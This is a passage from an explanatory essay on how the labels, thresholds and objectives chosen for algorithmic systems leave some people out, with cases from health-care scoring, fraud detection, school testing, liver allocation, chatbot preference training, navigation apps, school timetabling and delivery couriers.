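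UnitedHealth also pointed out that hospitals were meant to combine the score with a doctor's knowledge of the patient. The hospital's records give this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

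In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer describes creating the revised version with the company and finding similar results with other partners, inside and outside health care. However, the 84 per cent reduction comes from a retrained model and does not measure any change in the care patients received.

The same research group turned its experience into a procedure for other organisations. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) recommends listing every algorithm in use, screening each one, retraining or suspending those that fail, and making a senior person responsible for continuing oversight. To screen an algorithm, someone writes down what it should predict (its "ideal target") and what it does predict (its "actual target"). Finding the actual target can take some effort. In the playbook's worked example, the head of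 a health team calls the tool a "risk engine" but can't name the variable it predicts, and the answer turns up in the developer's promotional materials.

They contrast a wrong label with the problem in pulse oximeters, devices that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. An oximeter estimates the right quantity, but does so poorly in Black patients, so comparing its accuracy across groups can reveal the fault. The cost model would have looked fine in the same comparison. The group has found wrong labels to be the more common problem in its work with dozens of organisations, although those organisations are not a representative sample.

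Researchers have since tried to catch bad labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the health-cost case. With data on 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, AEquity could identify which of three labels would produce the least bias. It can compare only labels that have already been recorded, so it won't reveal a need that is missing from the data.

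Inputs can have a similar fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but identify people who use a lot of health care. The checklist also covers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the care-management case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased.

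### Patients' reports and radiologists' grades

Sometimes the people affected can supply a better label than experts can. Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than white patients do. Radiologists grade the disease from X-rays on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on white British populations. Most of the racial gap in pain remains unexplained after adjusting for this grade. One interpretation is that the extra pain comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

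Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested whether the radiologists' grade missed causes of pain inside the knee. They had X-rays from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network on 25,049 images from 2,877 of these people, mainly to predict the pain each patient reported, and tested it on the other 1,295. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades and measurements as secondary targets, so the patients' reports did not completely replace the experts' view.

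On the study's 100-point pain scale, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' standard grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The standard grade therefore accounted for 9 per cent of the gap and the network's prediction for 43 per cent. The network also predicted pain better than the standard grade within racial groups, so it is unlikely to have been merely detecting race from the images.

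How much of the racial gap a network accounted for depended heavily on whose X-rays were in its training data. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the standard grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much.

The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. If surgeons required both severe pain and severe disease, 11 per cent of Black patients' knees would qualify using the radiologists' grade and 22 per cent using the network's. These figures come from a simulation, and the researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the additional patients would benefit. Nor could they establish which features of the knee the network used. The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain, but the standard grade explained 10 per cent,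 so the X-rays contained information about pain that the usual label had left out.

Convenience helps to explain why nobody had used patients' own accounts of pain as the label. According to the slides, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' accounts are much harder to find. Convenience also made cost data attractive, since insurers already had them.

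### What a wrong decision costs

Even with a good label, a model usually produces only a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts. Suppose a benefits agency has a model that estimates the probability, p, that a claim is fraudulent. The agency can accuse an honest family (a false positive, with cost cFP) or miss a fraud (a false negative, with cost cFN).

If the agency flags the claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. If it lets the claim through, the expected cost is p × cFN. Flagging is cheaper when

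(1 − p) × cFP < p × cFN,

which rearranges to

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose a missed fraud costs 5,000 euros and a false alarm costs 200 euros in staff time. The rule then flags any family whose probability of fraud is above 200 / 5,200, or 3.8 per cent, including a family that is 95 per cent likely to be honest.

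If a false accusation also does 10,000 euros of harm to the family, through lost benefits, debt and distress, the cost of a false positive becomes 10,200 euros and the threshold rises to 10,200 / 15,200, or 67 per cent. The model and the families' probabilities haven't changed, but the agency should no longer accuse most of the people it would have accused before.

| Harm to a wrongly accused family (euros) | Threshold | Honest families flagged per fraud caught, at the threshold |
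|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.4% | 4.2 |
| 4,800 | 50% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 67.1% | 0.5 |

If an agency flags 100 claims that each have a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent, it catches about 10 frauds, worth 50,000 euros, and wastes 18,000 euros of staff time on 90 honest families. The agency's accounts show a gain of 32,000 euros. If each false accusation does 10,000 euros of harm, those 90 families lose 900,000 euros in total.

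Leaving out the harm of being wrongly accused sets its price at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. An agency might fairly object that nobody can price this harm reliably, but even a very cautious figure of 1,000 euros would raise the threshold fivefold.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. O'Sullivan (2026) recounts in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that the government had presented its automated system as a way to replace caseworkers' discretion with objective risk scoring. The system's design penalised dual nationality and low income as signs of deceit.

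O'Sullivan attributes the outcome to an instruction to recover as much money as possible, with no matching instruction to protect due process. The state gained from correct accusations, and families bore the harm from false ones. In the terms of the threshold rule, the cost of a false positive left out the harm to families. This is an interpretation, and O'Sullivan gives no figures for the threshold or for the costs officials had in mind. The formula illustrates the incentive but doesn't show whether the authorities made such a calculation, or what it was.

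The harm from a false positive also depends on what an agency does after the model flags someone. If a caseworker calls to ask for a missing receipt, an honest family loses ten minutes, and a fairly low threshold may be reasonable. If the agency stops the family's payments and demands the money back, the same threshold can ruin people. An agency can therefore reduce the harm by investigating before it punishes anyone, even with the same model and threshold.

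A higher threshold is less useful when the label is distorted. O'Sullivan points out that agencies often train fraud models on records of past enforcement, and that authorities have watched poor and minority groups more closely than others. Those records therefore include a larger share of the offences committed by these groups than of those committed by everyone else. A model trained on them might give a family a 70 per cent chance of fraud, above even the stricter threshold of 67 per cent, partly because investigators have spent years looking at families like it.

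### Can an audit find the wrong objective?

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors have argued that an explicit objective can be audited in a way that human discretion cannot, and the health-care case supports them. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, so they could trace the disparity to the label and test alternatives. The manufacturer could then repeat the analysis on millions of patients. Nobody could do the same with a few hundred doctors, who may not know why they referred one patient and not another.

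Ragnedda and Ruiu reply that an audit may certify the wrong goal if it begins after an institution has chosen the objective. Most technical audits check whether a system performs consistently and whether its error rates differ between groups, and the cost model could have done well on such checks. They worry that the audit then makes a political choice about what to predict look authoritative to the public. O'Sullivan similarly argues that, in fraud detection, investigating poor families at the same rate across racial groups would do nothing for someone who objects to singling out poor families at all.

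Ragnedda and Ruiu's argument limits Kleinberg's claim more than it refutes it. The same health-care algorithm passes an audit based on cost and fails one based on illness, so the result depends on whether the auditor may question the label and has data beyond it. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, which they describe as unusual because companies generally keep the workings of such algorithms private. The playbook's advice is close to Ragnedda and Ruiu's position. It warns that no basic check will expose a wrong label, and that a person has to state what the algorithm should be predicting.

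Rules only partly address this. As Ragnedda and Ruiu note, New York City requires bias audits for certain automated hiring tools. The EU's AI Act provides for conformity assessments and, for some users of high-risk systems, impact assessments, but the EU has postponed the relevant requirements. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why they thought the proxy represented the underlying goal. They also want it to establish who benefits, who bears the errors, who controls the system and who can contest its decisions.

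Those questions apply to error costs as well as labels. An auditor who knows that the benefits agency flags claims above 3.8 per cent, and that it values a missed fraud at 5,000 euros, can use the formula to calculate that the agency puts the cost of a false accusation at 200 euros. That would be very hard to do with a caseworker's hunch. But the auditor can't tell that 200 euros is too low without also finding out what happened to the families.

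## Thresholds and averages: people who are counted but cannot change the score

Some people may have no influence on what an organisation does even if it chooses a good label, weighs its errors fairly and holds accurate data on everyone. This happened to the households on the parcel firm's night route when every plan met the firm's limit of 500.

### Marginal effect on the score

A person's marginal effect on the score is how much the score changes when that person's situation improves a little and everyone else's stays the same. This is ∂S/∂w, where S is the score and w measures how well the person is doing. An optimiser with a limited budget raises the score most by spending where the marginal effect per euro is highest, so it helps someone whose marginal effect is zero only by accident.

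Suppose a class has five pupils and a pass mark of 60. The table shows what happens to three possible scores if one pupil gains five marks.

| Pupil's present mark | Pass rate (now 40%) | Average mark (now 57.8) | Lowest mark (now 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | No change | +1 | +5 |
| 45 | No change | +1 | No change |
| 58 | +20 points | +1 | No change |
| 71 | No change | +1 | No change |
| 93 | No change | +1 | No change |

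If the school is judged on its pass rate, only the pupil on 58 is worth tutoring. The pupil on 22 could make remarkable progress in a year and reach 59, but the pass rate would stay at 40 per cent. It would also stay the same if the pupil on 93 fell to 60.

An average has the advantage that a one-point change in any pupil's score moves it by the same amount, but that amount shrinks as the group grows. Suppose an online service has a million users who rate it 8 out of 10 on average, and an update makes it useless for 1,000 of them, whose ratings drop from 8 to 0. The average falls to 7.992, and a dashboard that rounds to one decimal place still displays 8.0.

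An average can improve even when some people lose heavily. If a redesign saves 999,000 users one minute each and costs the other 1,000 users ten hours each, the average saving is about 0.4 minutes per user. Someone who knew about those 1,000 people might still approve the redesign, but someone who saw only the average wouldn't know there was a tradeoff to consider.

### Pupils near the pass mark

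From 2002, the No Child Left Behind Act judged American schools by the percentage of pupils who passed state tests. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach studied test scores in Chicago's public schools after the Act and after similar reforms by the district in 1996. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among those furthest behind.

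The same pattern appeared after two reforms six years apart, so it is less likely to be a coincidence than a change seen after only one. The difficulty of the pass mark also varied between grades and years, which helps separate the effect of the pass mark from the effect of testing in general. Studies elsewhere have had mixed findings, perhaps because the tests and schools differed. The Chicago result shows that the weakest pupils missed out on gains, not that their scores fell.

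Researchers can use fieldwork to learn what teachers did, which test scores don't record. In *Below the bubble* (2005), the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described how an urban elementary school in Texas responded to the state's rating system. Teachers diverted resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they thought were on the threshold of passing. They also favoured "accountable" pupils, whose results counted towards the school's rating, and used special education referrals to try to remove pupils who might damage it. If a pupil's results don't count, no change in their mark affects the rating, so growth near the threshold can't help that pupil either.

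The district treated high test scores as the definition of good teaching, and Booher-Jennings found that this changed how teachers saw their profession and one another. She doesn't attribute the triage to simple cynicism. She studied one school, so her findings show how such triage can work but not how common it is.

*Educational Triage in D.C.* (Jennings, 2009) describes "Saturday Scholars", a $1.5 million tutoring scheme in Washington, D.C. for elementary pupils who were failing the city's test. About 20,000 pupils, or two in three, had failed in reading or maths the year before. The scheme took about 2,500 of them and openly targeted those who had just missed the pass mark. Pass rates then rose by 8 percentage points in reading and 11 in maths, and journalists treated the rise as evidence that the chancellor's reforms were working.

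Jennings argues that the 2,500 pupils in the scheme could account for almost all of the improvement by answering a few more questions correctly. Her figures imply about 30,000 elementary pupils, so 2,500 more passes would raise the pass rate by 8.3 percentage points. That would account for the whole rise in reading and about three-quarters of the rise in maths. Her claim is an upper limit, though, because it requires every pupil in the scheme to have failed both subjects and then passed both. Even so, a city could get close to its headline result without teaching anything to the other 17,500 pupils.

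Her remedy is to measure how much each pupil improves instead of whether the pupil passes, so that a rise from 22 to 40 counts. Texas now includes growth in its ratings, but its method creates a new range in which improvement has no effect. According to the Bush Center, 70 per cent of a school's 2026 rating comes from the higher of its achievement and progress scores. The progress score reflects either pupils' growth or a comparison with schools that have similar levels of poverty. If a school has 85 for achievement and 75 for progress, raising progress to 84 adds nothing to that part of the rating. The other 30 per cent depends on narrowing gaps between groups of pupils, so the weakest pupils may still count there.

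### Five years of life after a liver transplant

The cut-off in a score can also apply to time. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, changed how it matches livers from deceased donors to adult patients. Previously, a liver went first to the local transplant centre, which chose the sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the new aim as giving each liver to the patient most likely to benefit. The organisation expected this to save more years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

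The Transplant Benefit Score matches donor livers to patients using 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind it in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One estimates survival on the waiting list and the other estimates survival after a transplant. The benefit is roughly the difference between the two estimates. A patient's score changes with each donor, and according to the British Liver Trust, the liver goes to the patient on the national list who scores highest for it, if doctors agree that it is suitable.

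The designers had little long-term data, so they counted survival over only five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, objects that this underestimates the benefit for younger people. The example below uses invented patients to show why.

| Patient | Years lived out of the next five without a transplant | With a transplant | Benefit counted | Benefit over a lifetime |
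|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 11 |
| Aged 30, slow disease | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 30 |
| Aged 30, urgent disease | 0.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 33 |

The patient with slow disease could gain at most 1.5 years in the calculation, because they are expected to live 3.5 of the five counted years without a transplant. Even if a new drug gave this patient another decade of life after a transplant, the 65-year-old would still come first, because years after the fifth don't change the score.

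The five-year limit doesn't explain everything that critics have found. In the table, the 30-year-old with urgent disease ranks first. But a 2024 modelling study by Attia and co-workers, quoted by PSC Support, found that the real algorithm predicts more benefit as patients get older. Older patients, even some not ill enough to meet the UK's minimum criteria for joining the list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with urgent disease. A young person close to death has plenty to gain within five years, so this result suggests a problem with how the models weight age as well as with the time limit. The charities raise the two as separate concerns, and extending the limit might fix only one of them.

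After the scheme began, fewer people died in the short term while waiting, and death rates evened out across ages, but livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Someone who cares most about preventing deaths on the list could reasonably defend that trade-off. A longer time limit would move some livers back to younger patients, but it would rely on survival forecasts, which become less certain with each extra year.

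Patients and doctors can't easily judge the exchange if they don't know how the score works. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) called for more transparency. The charities want independent experts to review the calculation, and they want the scheme to consider quality of life. One patient described an itch from liver disease so constant that sleep was almost impossible, but such suffering doesn't necessarily shorten predicted survival.

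NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022. The charities say that monitoring also led to an adjustment for patients with liver cancer, whom the algorithm had affected in an unintended way. They asked whether the adjustment had worked. In *Your voice matters* (2025), the British Liver Trust invited patients to contribute to a review of whether the scheme should continue unchanged. NHS Blood and Transplant still offers livers through the scheme under its policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in force from 3 October that year.

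### Pooled preferences in chatbot training

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the choices directly. Either way, developers usually pool the choices without recording who made them.

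Suppose 70 per cent of raters belong to one group and 30 per cent to another, and a question has two possible answers, A and B. The majority slightly prefers A. The minority strongly prefers B, perhaps because A gives advice that is dangerous for people with their medical condition. The usual statistical model assumes that a rater picks A with probability

σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(a) = eᵃ / (1 + eᵃ).

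Here u is how much a rater values an answer. Suppose u is 1 higher for A than for B among the majority (70 per cent of raters), and 5 higher for B than for A among the minority (30 per cent). A majority rater then picks A 73.1 per cent of the time, and a minority rater picks it 0.7 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.7 × 73.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 51.4 per cent of comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. But B has the higher average u, because A's average advantage over B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

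If the minority's gap were 50 instead of 5, A would still win 51.2 per cent. A minority rater can't pick B more than 100 per cent of the time, so beyond a certain point, having more at stake doesn't change the data. The minority's marginal effect on which answer wins is zero, as it was for the pupil on 22.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the data, such as which group a rater belongs to. They proved that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters compare every pair equally often, an answer's rank depends on its average win rate against the others.

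This means that adding answers to the comparison can change which one gets the highest reward, even if no rater changes their mind. Suppose the majority now ranks four answers A, B, C, D, the minority ranks them B, C, D, A, and nobody makes mistakes. If raters compare only A and B, A wins 70 per cent of the time. If they compare all four, A still wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, but B wins 30 per cent against A and every comparison with C and D, for an average of 77 per cent. The minority's first choice now gets the highest reward because raters also compared C and D, which nobody ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can use a wide range as a sign of disagreement.

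### Rules for combining groups

Other researchers propose learning a separate reward for each group or each person. This makes the disagreement visible, and it may solve the problem if a chatbot can give each user a different answer. But when one decision affects everybody, someone still has to choose a rule for combining the rewards. Someone would also have to choose such a rule in a public consultation on how the model should behave. Social choice theory compares rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision.

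Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure what each person gains from a model compared with one that picks between two answers by tossing a coin. For a single question, the gain is

(u(A) − u(B)) × (probability that the model gives A − ½).

The table applies their formula to the 70 and 30 per cent groups, with gaps of 1 and 5.

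| Rule | Chance of A | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the answer with the higher pooled reward | 100% | +0.5 | −2.5 | −0.40 |
| Follow the favourite of one rater drawn at random | 70% | +0.2 | −1.0 | −0.16 |
| Match the pooled choices | 51.4% | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Make the worse-off group as well off as possible | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest average, with no group losing more than 0.25 | 25% | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.20 |
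| Highest average | 0% | −0.5 | +2.5 | +0.40 |

Most of the harm to the minority comes from maximising the reward, which turns a 51.4 per cent preference into a certainty. A model that only reproduced the pooled choices would do them little harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that pushing a model further in the direction it already favours helps people whose preferences agree with that direction across the questions it will face, and harms those whose preferences go against it. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so real training tends to stop short of the table's top row.

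Maximin means making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and the MaxMin-RLHF method applies it to chatbots. With one question and two opposed groups, it can only toss a coin. It does better across several questions if the groups care about different ones. Suppose that on a second question the majority's gap is 5 and the minority's is 1, again in opposite directions. If the minority gets its preferred answer on the first question and the majority on the second, each group loses 0.5 on one question and gains 2.5 on the other, compared with tossing a coin on both.

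Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find such exchanges across all the questions a model will face. They summarise the model's behaviour in a list of numbers that they call its impact, and each person's gain is a weighted sum of those numbers. The set of possible impacts is convex, meaning that it includes every blend of any two of its members. This makes it fairly easy to find the highest average gain, with or without a limit on how much any person or group may lose. They then work back from the chosen impact to a model that produces it. They illustrate their rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save in an accident).

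All of this assumes that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features. It also needs a common scale for comparing people, which here comes from how consistently they choose. That is a shaky basis for deciding how much someone has at stake, because a tired rater who clicks almost at random looks the same as one who hardly cares.

Rules that use the strength of preferences also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the majority claimed a gap of 3 instead of 1, the highest-average rule would switch from B to A, because 0.7 × 3 is more than 0.3 × 5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody has a reason to lie under a rule that follows a random rater, or under a vote on each question that records only which answer people prefer. They don't regard lying as a major problem for chatbots today but expect it to matter more as systems make weightier decisions. However, a vote that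 ignores strength lets a majority with a mild preference override a minority with far more to lose.

### The cost of protecting the worst-off

Maximin can impose large losses on everyone else for a small gain to the worst off. Suppose one version of a chatbot is worth 9 points to each of 700 users and 3 points to each of the other 300. Another version is worth 3.2 points to each of the 700 and 3.1 to each of the 300. Maximin selects the second version, which gives the smaller group 30 more points in total and takes 4,060 from the larger one. Probably few people would choose it if they didn't know which group they would be in.

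The result also depends on how finely the users are divided. With enough small groups, one of them will have needs that no version meets well, and maximin will then select the version that serves that group best, even if it is much worse for almost everyone else. If developers have only twenty raters from a group, its low score may be mostly due to chance.

Maximin also leaves some people unable to change the score, as the pass rate does. In the class of five, only the pupil on 22 could change the lowest mark, so the pupil on 45 had no more influence than under the pass rate. Maximising the average subject to a minimum for each group prevents any group from falling below that minimum, while still giving every user some effect on the total. With a minimum of 3 points, this rule selects the first version of the chatbot. Somebody still has to set the minimum and decide which groups get one.

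## Costs that fall outside the model: bystanders, workers and ecosystems

A navigation app continuously receives positions and speeds from the drivers it routes through a village, but nothing from a villager who can't sleep because of the traffic. People outside a model's boundary usually supply no data, have no way to send complaints the system can use, and have no term in its objective. Giving equal weight to everyone in the data wouldn't help people who are missing from it.

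Harms and benefits to people outside a decision are both externalities. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of education, which tends to reduce crime and so helps people who never received that education. A decision-maker who ignores outsiders tends to cause them too much harm and provide them too little benefit.

### Putting a price on the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed the classic remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Whoever causes the harm should pay a charge equal to the harm done by one more unit of the activity. The harm then becomes part of that party's own costs, so minimising those costs takes it into account.

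Economists still teach a simplified version of one of Pigou's examples, in which two roads connect the same two places. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow road takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half the drivers took the wide road instead, the narrow road would take 30 minutes and the average trip would take 45.

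Drivers don't divide themselves this way because each one ignores the delay they cause others. If t(x) is the time the narrow road takes, an extra driver on it delays the rest by a total of x × t′(x), which here is 60x, or 30 minutes when half the drivers use that road. A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would make the two roads equally attractive at that point and keep the split at half.

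This toll covers only the harm to other drivers. If each car on the narrow road also disturbs the people who live there, by an amount worth 12 minutes of a driver's time, the best share of cars on that road falls from 50 to 40 per cent and the toll rises to 36 minutes. Even a perfect solution to the congestion problem could therefore send too many cars past people's houses.

To set such a charge, someone has to trace the harm to its cause, put a money value on the harm and have the power to collect. The charge also has to be large enough to change the firm's choice. At 10,000 parcels a night, plan A costs the parcel firm 1,000 euros less than plan B but wakes 360 more households, so any charge above 2.78 euros per household woken would make plan B cheaper. Plan C emits 1.6 tonnes less CO2 than plan B but costs 3,000 euros more, so a carbon price alone would have to exceed 1,875 euros a tonne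 for the firm to choose plan C instead of paying for the extra emissions.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the parties could sometimes resolve a harm by bargaining, without a tax, if bargaining cost little. Bargaining is hard for 400 households losing sleep, who would first have to find one another. Laufer and colleagues note that people outside a company may face barriers to contracting with it or protecting themselves from the harm.

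### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps are designed to improve each driver's own journey and ignore local authorities' traffic plans, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) points out that the time saved by leaving a main road is sometimes negligible. An app that minimises travel time will still recommend the detour, however many people live along it.

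Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is barely wide enough for two small cars to pass. The town's police chief said in *You Can Get There From Here* (Communications of the ACM) that it normally carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day. Whenever there was an accident or delay on the nearby interstate, navigation apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane, some in coaches or lorries with 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and needed towing. The town eventually made the lane one-way.

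For *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) screened 3,052 news articles to find out what kinds of harm residents report, and kept 90 that each described a separate incident. Of these, 59 described apps diverting traffic onto residential routes or short cuts, 21 involved heavy lorries and 9 involved accidents. Street closures, turn bans and other local government measures mostly worked, while residents' own efforts were much less successful. The articles show what can happen but not how often, because news outlets don't cover streets that become quieter when an app sends drivers elsewhere.

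A simulation of three Italian cities in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that navigation apps may usually move traffic towards major roads rather than away from them. As the share of drivers following an app rose from zero to 100 per cent, the share of CO2 emissions on major roads rose from 18 to 36 per cent in Florence, from 10 to 26 per cent in Milan and from 26 to 34 per cent in Rome.

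This doesn't contradict what happened on Hall Lane. The researchers requested routes for typical traffic and deliberately left out the accidents and roadworks that fill Hall Lane with traffic. They also couldn't include Waze, the app named in many of the complaints. People also live beside major roads, so concentrating traffic there moves the externality without removing it.

Adding an environmental measure to each driver's objective may not help much. In the same simulation, a service that weighed fuel use against travel time produced CO2 trends similar to those of the ordinary services, because total emissions depend on how everyone's routes combine. *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* (2024) cites research in which "green" routes reduced CO2 but increased exposure to nitrogen oxides, which harm people nearby.

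*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities in which Google tested a wider objective. On alternate days, Google Maps penalised about 100 congested road segments in each city and steered drivers towards alternatives with similar travel times and road types. This changed the recommended route for under 2 per cent of trips. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2 per cent, and fuel consumption per unit of distance fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent.

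In terms of Pigou's two roads, the experiment counted the delay to other drivers. It may also have protected some residents, because the alternatives had to be similar types of road. But the reported results are speeds, travel times, fuel use and emissions, which don't show whether people living on any road that became busier could still sleep or cross safely.

Residents can influence an app in one way, by making their street slower. Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in intersections, and the apps then received data showing lower speeds. *POTs* (2018) turns this tactic into an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to alter as little road as possible while making the drive through town take longer than the highway. This tactic would probably work, but the residents would have to drive on the slower roads too.

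### Boston's school timetable

In 2017, Boston's public schools held a contest to redesign their bus routes and school hours. Buses took up more than a tenth of the budget, and staggered school hours let each bus make several trips. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT won both parts, as the law professor Ellen Goodman recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019).

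The new school timetable was designed to do much more than cut costs. It aimed to start more high schools after 8 a.m., because early starts harm teenagers' health, and to send fewer young children home after 4 p.m. It also accommodated students with special needs and shared the best start times more equally between racial groups. Under the old timetable, a start between 8 and 9 a.m. was the most common only for white students, and just 39 per cent of them had one. The new plan gave such a start to about 54 per cent of every major group. The district expected to save up to $15 million a year.

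Boston Public Schools' plan for new start times would have changed the hours of 105 of the district's 125 schools, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Parents said they would have to pay for more after-school care or rearrange their jobs, and some would have had children on three different bus schedules. The plan's stated goals covered buses, schools and students' hours, but not how the new hours would fit together for a household with children at several schools.

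The Regulatory Review reports that officials had presented "minimizing overall change in the system" to the school committee as a possible goal, but other goals were chosen. Without a penalty for change, moving a school's start time by two hours did not count against the plan.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and the superintendent withdrew it on 22 December 2017, the same month it came out. He wrote that it would have disrupted families more than intended. The district kept the new bus routing, which eliminated nearly 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

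In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, the MIT professor Joi Ito describes coming to doubt his part in the campaign. He had co-signed an article criticising how the city decided what to optimise. The researchers later showed him a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all white, in a school system where about 15 per cent of families are white. The old timetable had disadvantaged mostly lower-income families, and Ito concluded that the new one was better overall.

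He points out that Boston had last reorganised its start times in 1990, so most people had come to treat the resulting unfairness as normal. Withdrawing a plan because it leaves out harm to some people can restore an arrangement that leaves out harm to others.

However, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a civil-rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, arguing that lower-income households had less flexibility to adjust, so the protest wasn't only a defence of privilege. A parent who can't change shifts may lose more by moving to a better start time than a richer parent loses by moving to a worse one. Sharing good start times equally therefore doesn't spread the burden of change evenly. The model could have penalised large changes, perhaps with extra weight for families with children at different schools, but this would have made start times less equal.

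### Delivery couriers and the clock

Unlike residents and parents, couriers are tracked by a delivery platform throughout the working day, but the platform's objective can still omit their safety. In 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* investigated how algorithms kept reducing the time couriers had for each order. The article, translated by Chuang (2020), describes couriers breaking traffic rules to keep up while the system's developers celebrated the shorter times as a technical triumph.

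A simple feedback loop could produce this result. Suppose a journey takes 32 minutes if the rider obeys every traffic light and 28 minutes if the rider runs two red ones. Riders who face a 30-minute limit will tend to run the lights. A model that learns from completed trips then estimates that the journey takes 28 minutes. If the platform shortens the limit to match, riders have to run both lights just to arrive on time. The data include arrival times but not the risks riders took, so the loop can endanger riders without anyone intending it.

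Police figures are consistent with the riders' accounts. In the first half of 2019, couriers in Shanghai were involved in 325 road accidents, with five deaths, according to Caixin Global's *Driven by algorithms, food giants' delivery riders win small reprieve* (2020). Sixth Tone reports that in Guangzhou, riders for the two main platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, committed over half of about 2,000 traffic violations in September 2018. But these figures are not adjusted for how far couriers ride, and they do not compare riders under tight and loose time limits. The best evidence that tight limits lead riders to break traffic rules is testimony, such as a former Meituan rider's statement that it was often impossible to deliver on time without running red lights.

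Meituan says it puts rider safety first. According to Seow and Zhang (2021), it calculates the time for a journey in four ways, uses the longest and adds a buffer. One rider they interviewed objected that the time also covers cooking, which riders can't control. If the estimates rely on trips by riders who broke the rules, even the longest may not leave enough time to ride safely.

The platforms relaxed their delivery time limits after the 2020 investigation, as South China Morning Post's *Meituan, Ele.me relax food delivery time targets after backlash* reports. Meituan later worked on giving riders extra time in abnormal conditions, such as surges in orders, according to Caixin Global's *Meituan offers glimpse into how takeout delivery times are set* (2021). TechNode's *Meituan pilots policy to log off overworked delivery riders automatically* (2024) describes a trial, begun that year, that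 logs off riders who work excessively long hours. Logging riders off limits exhaustion, but it doesn't make deliveries less rushed, and it takes income from riders who need it.

### Forests and national accounts

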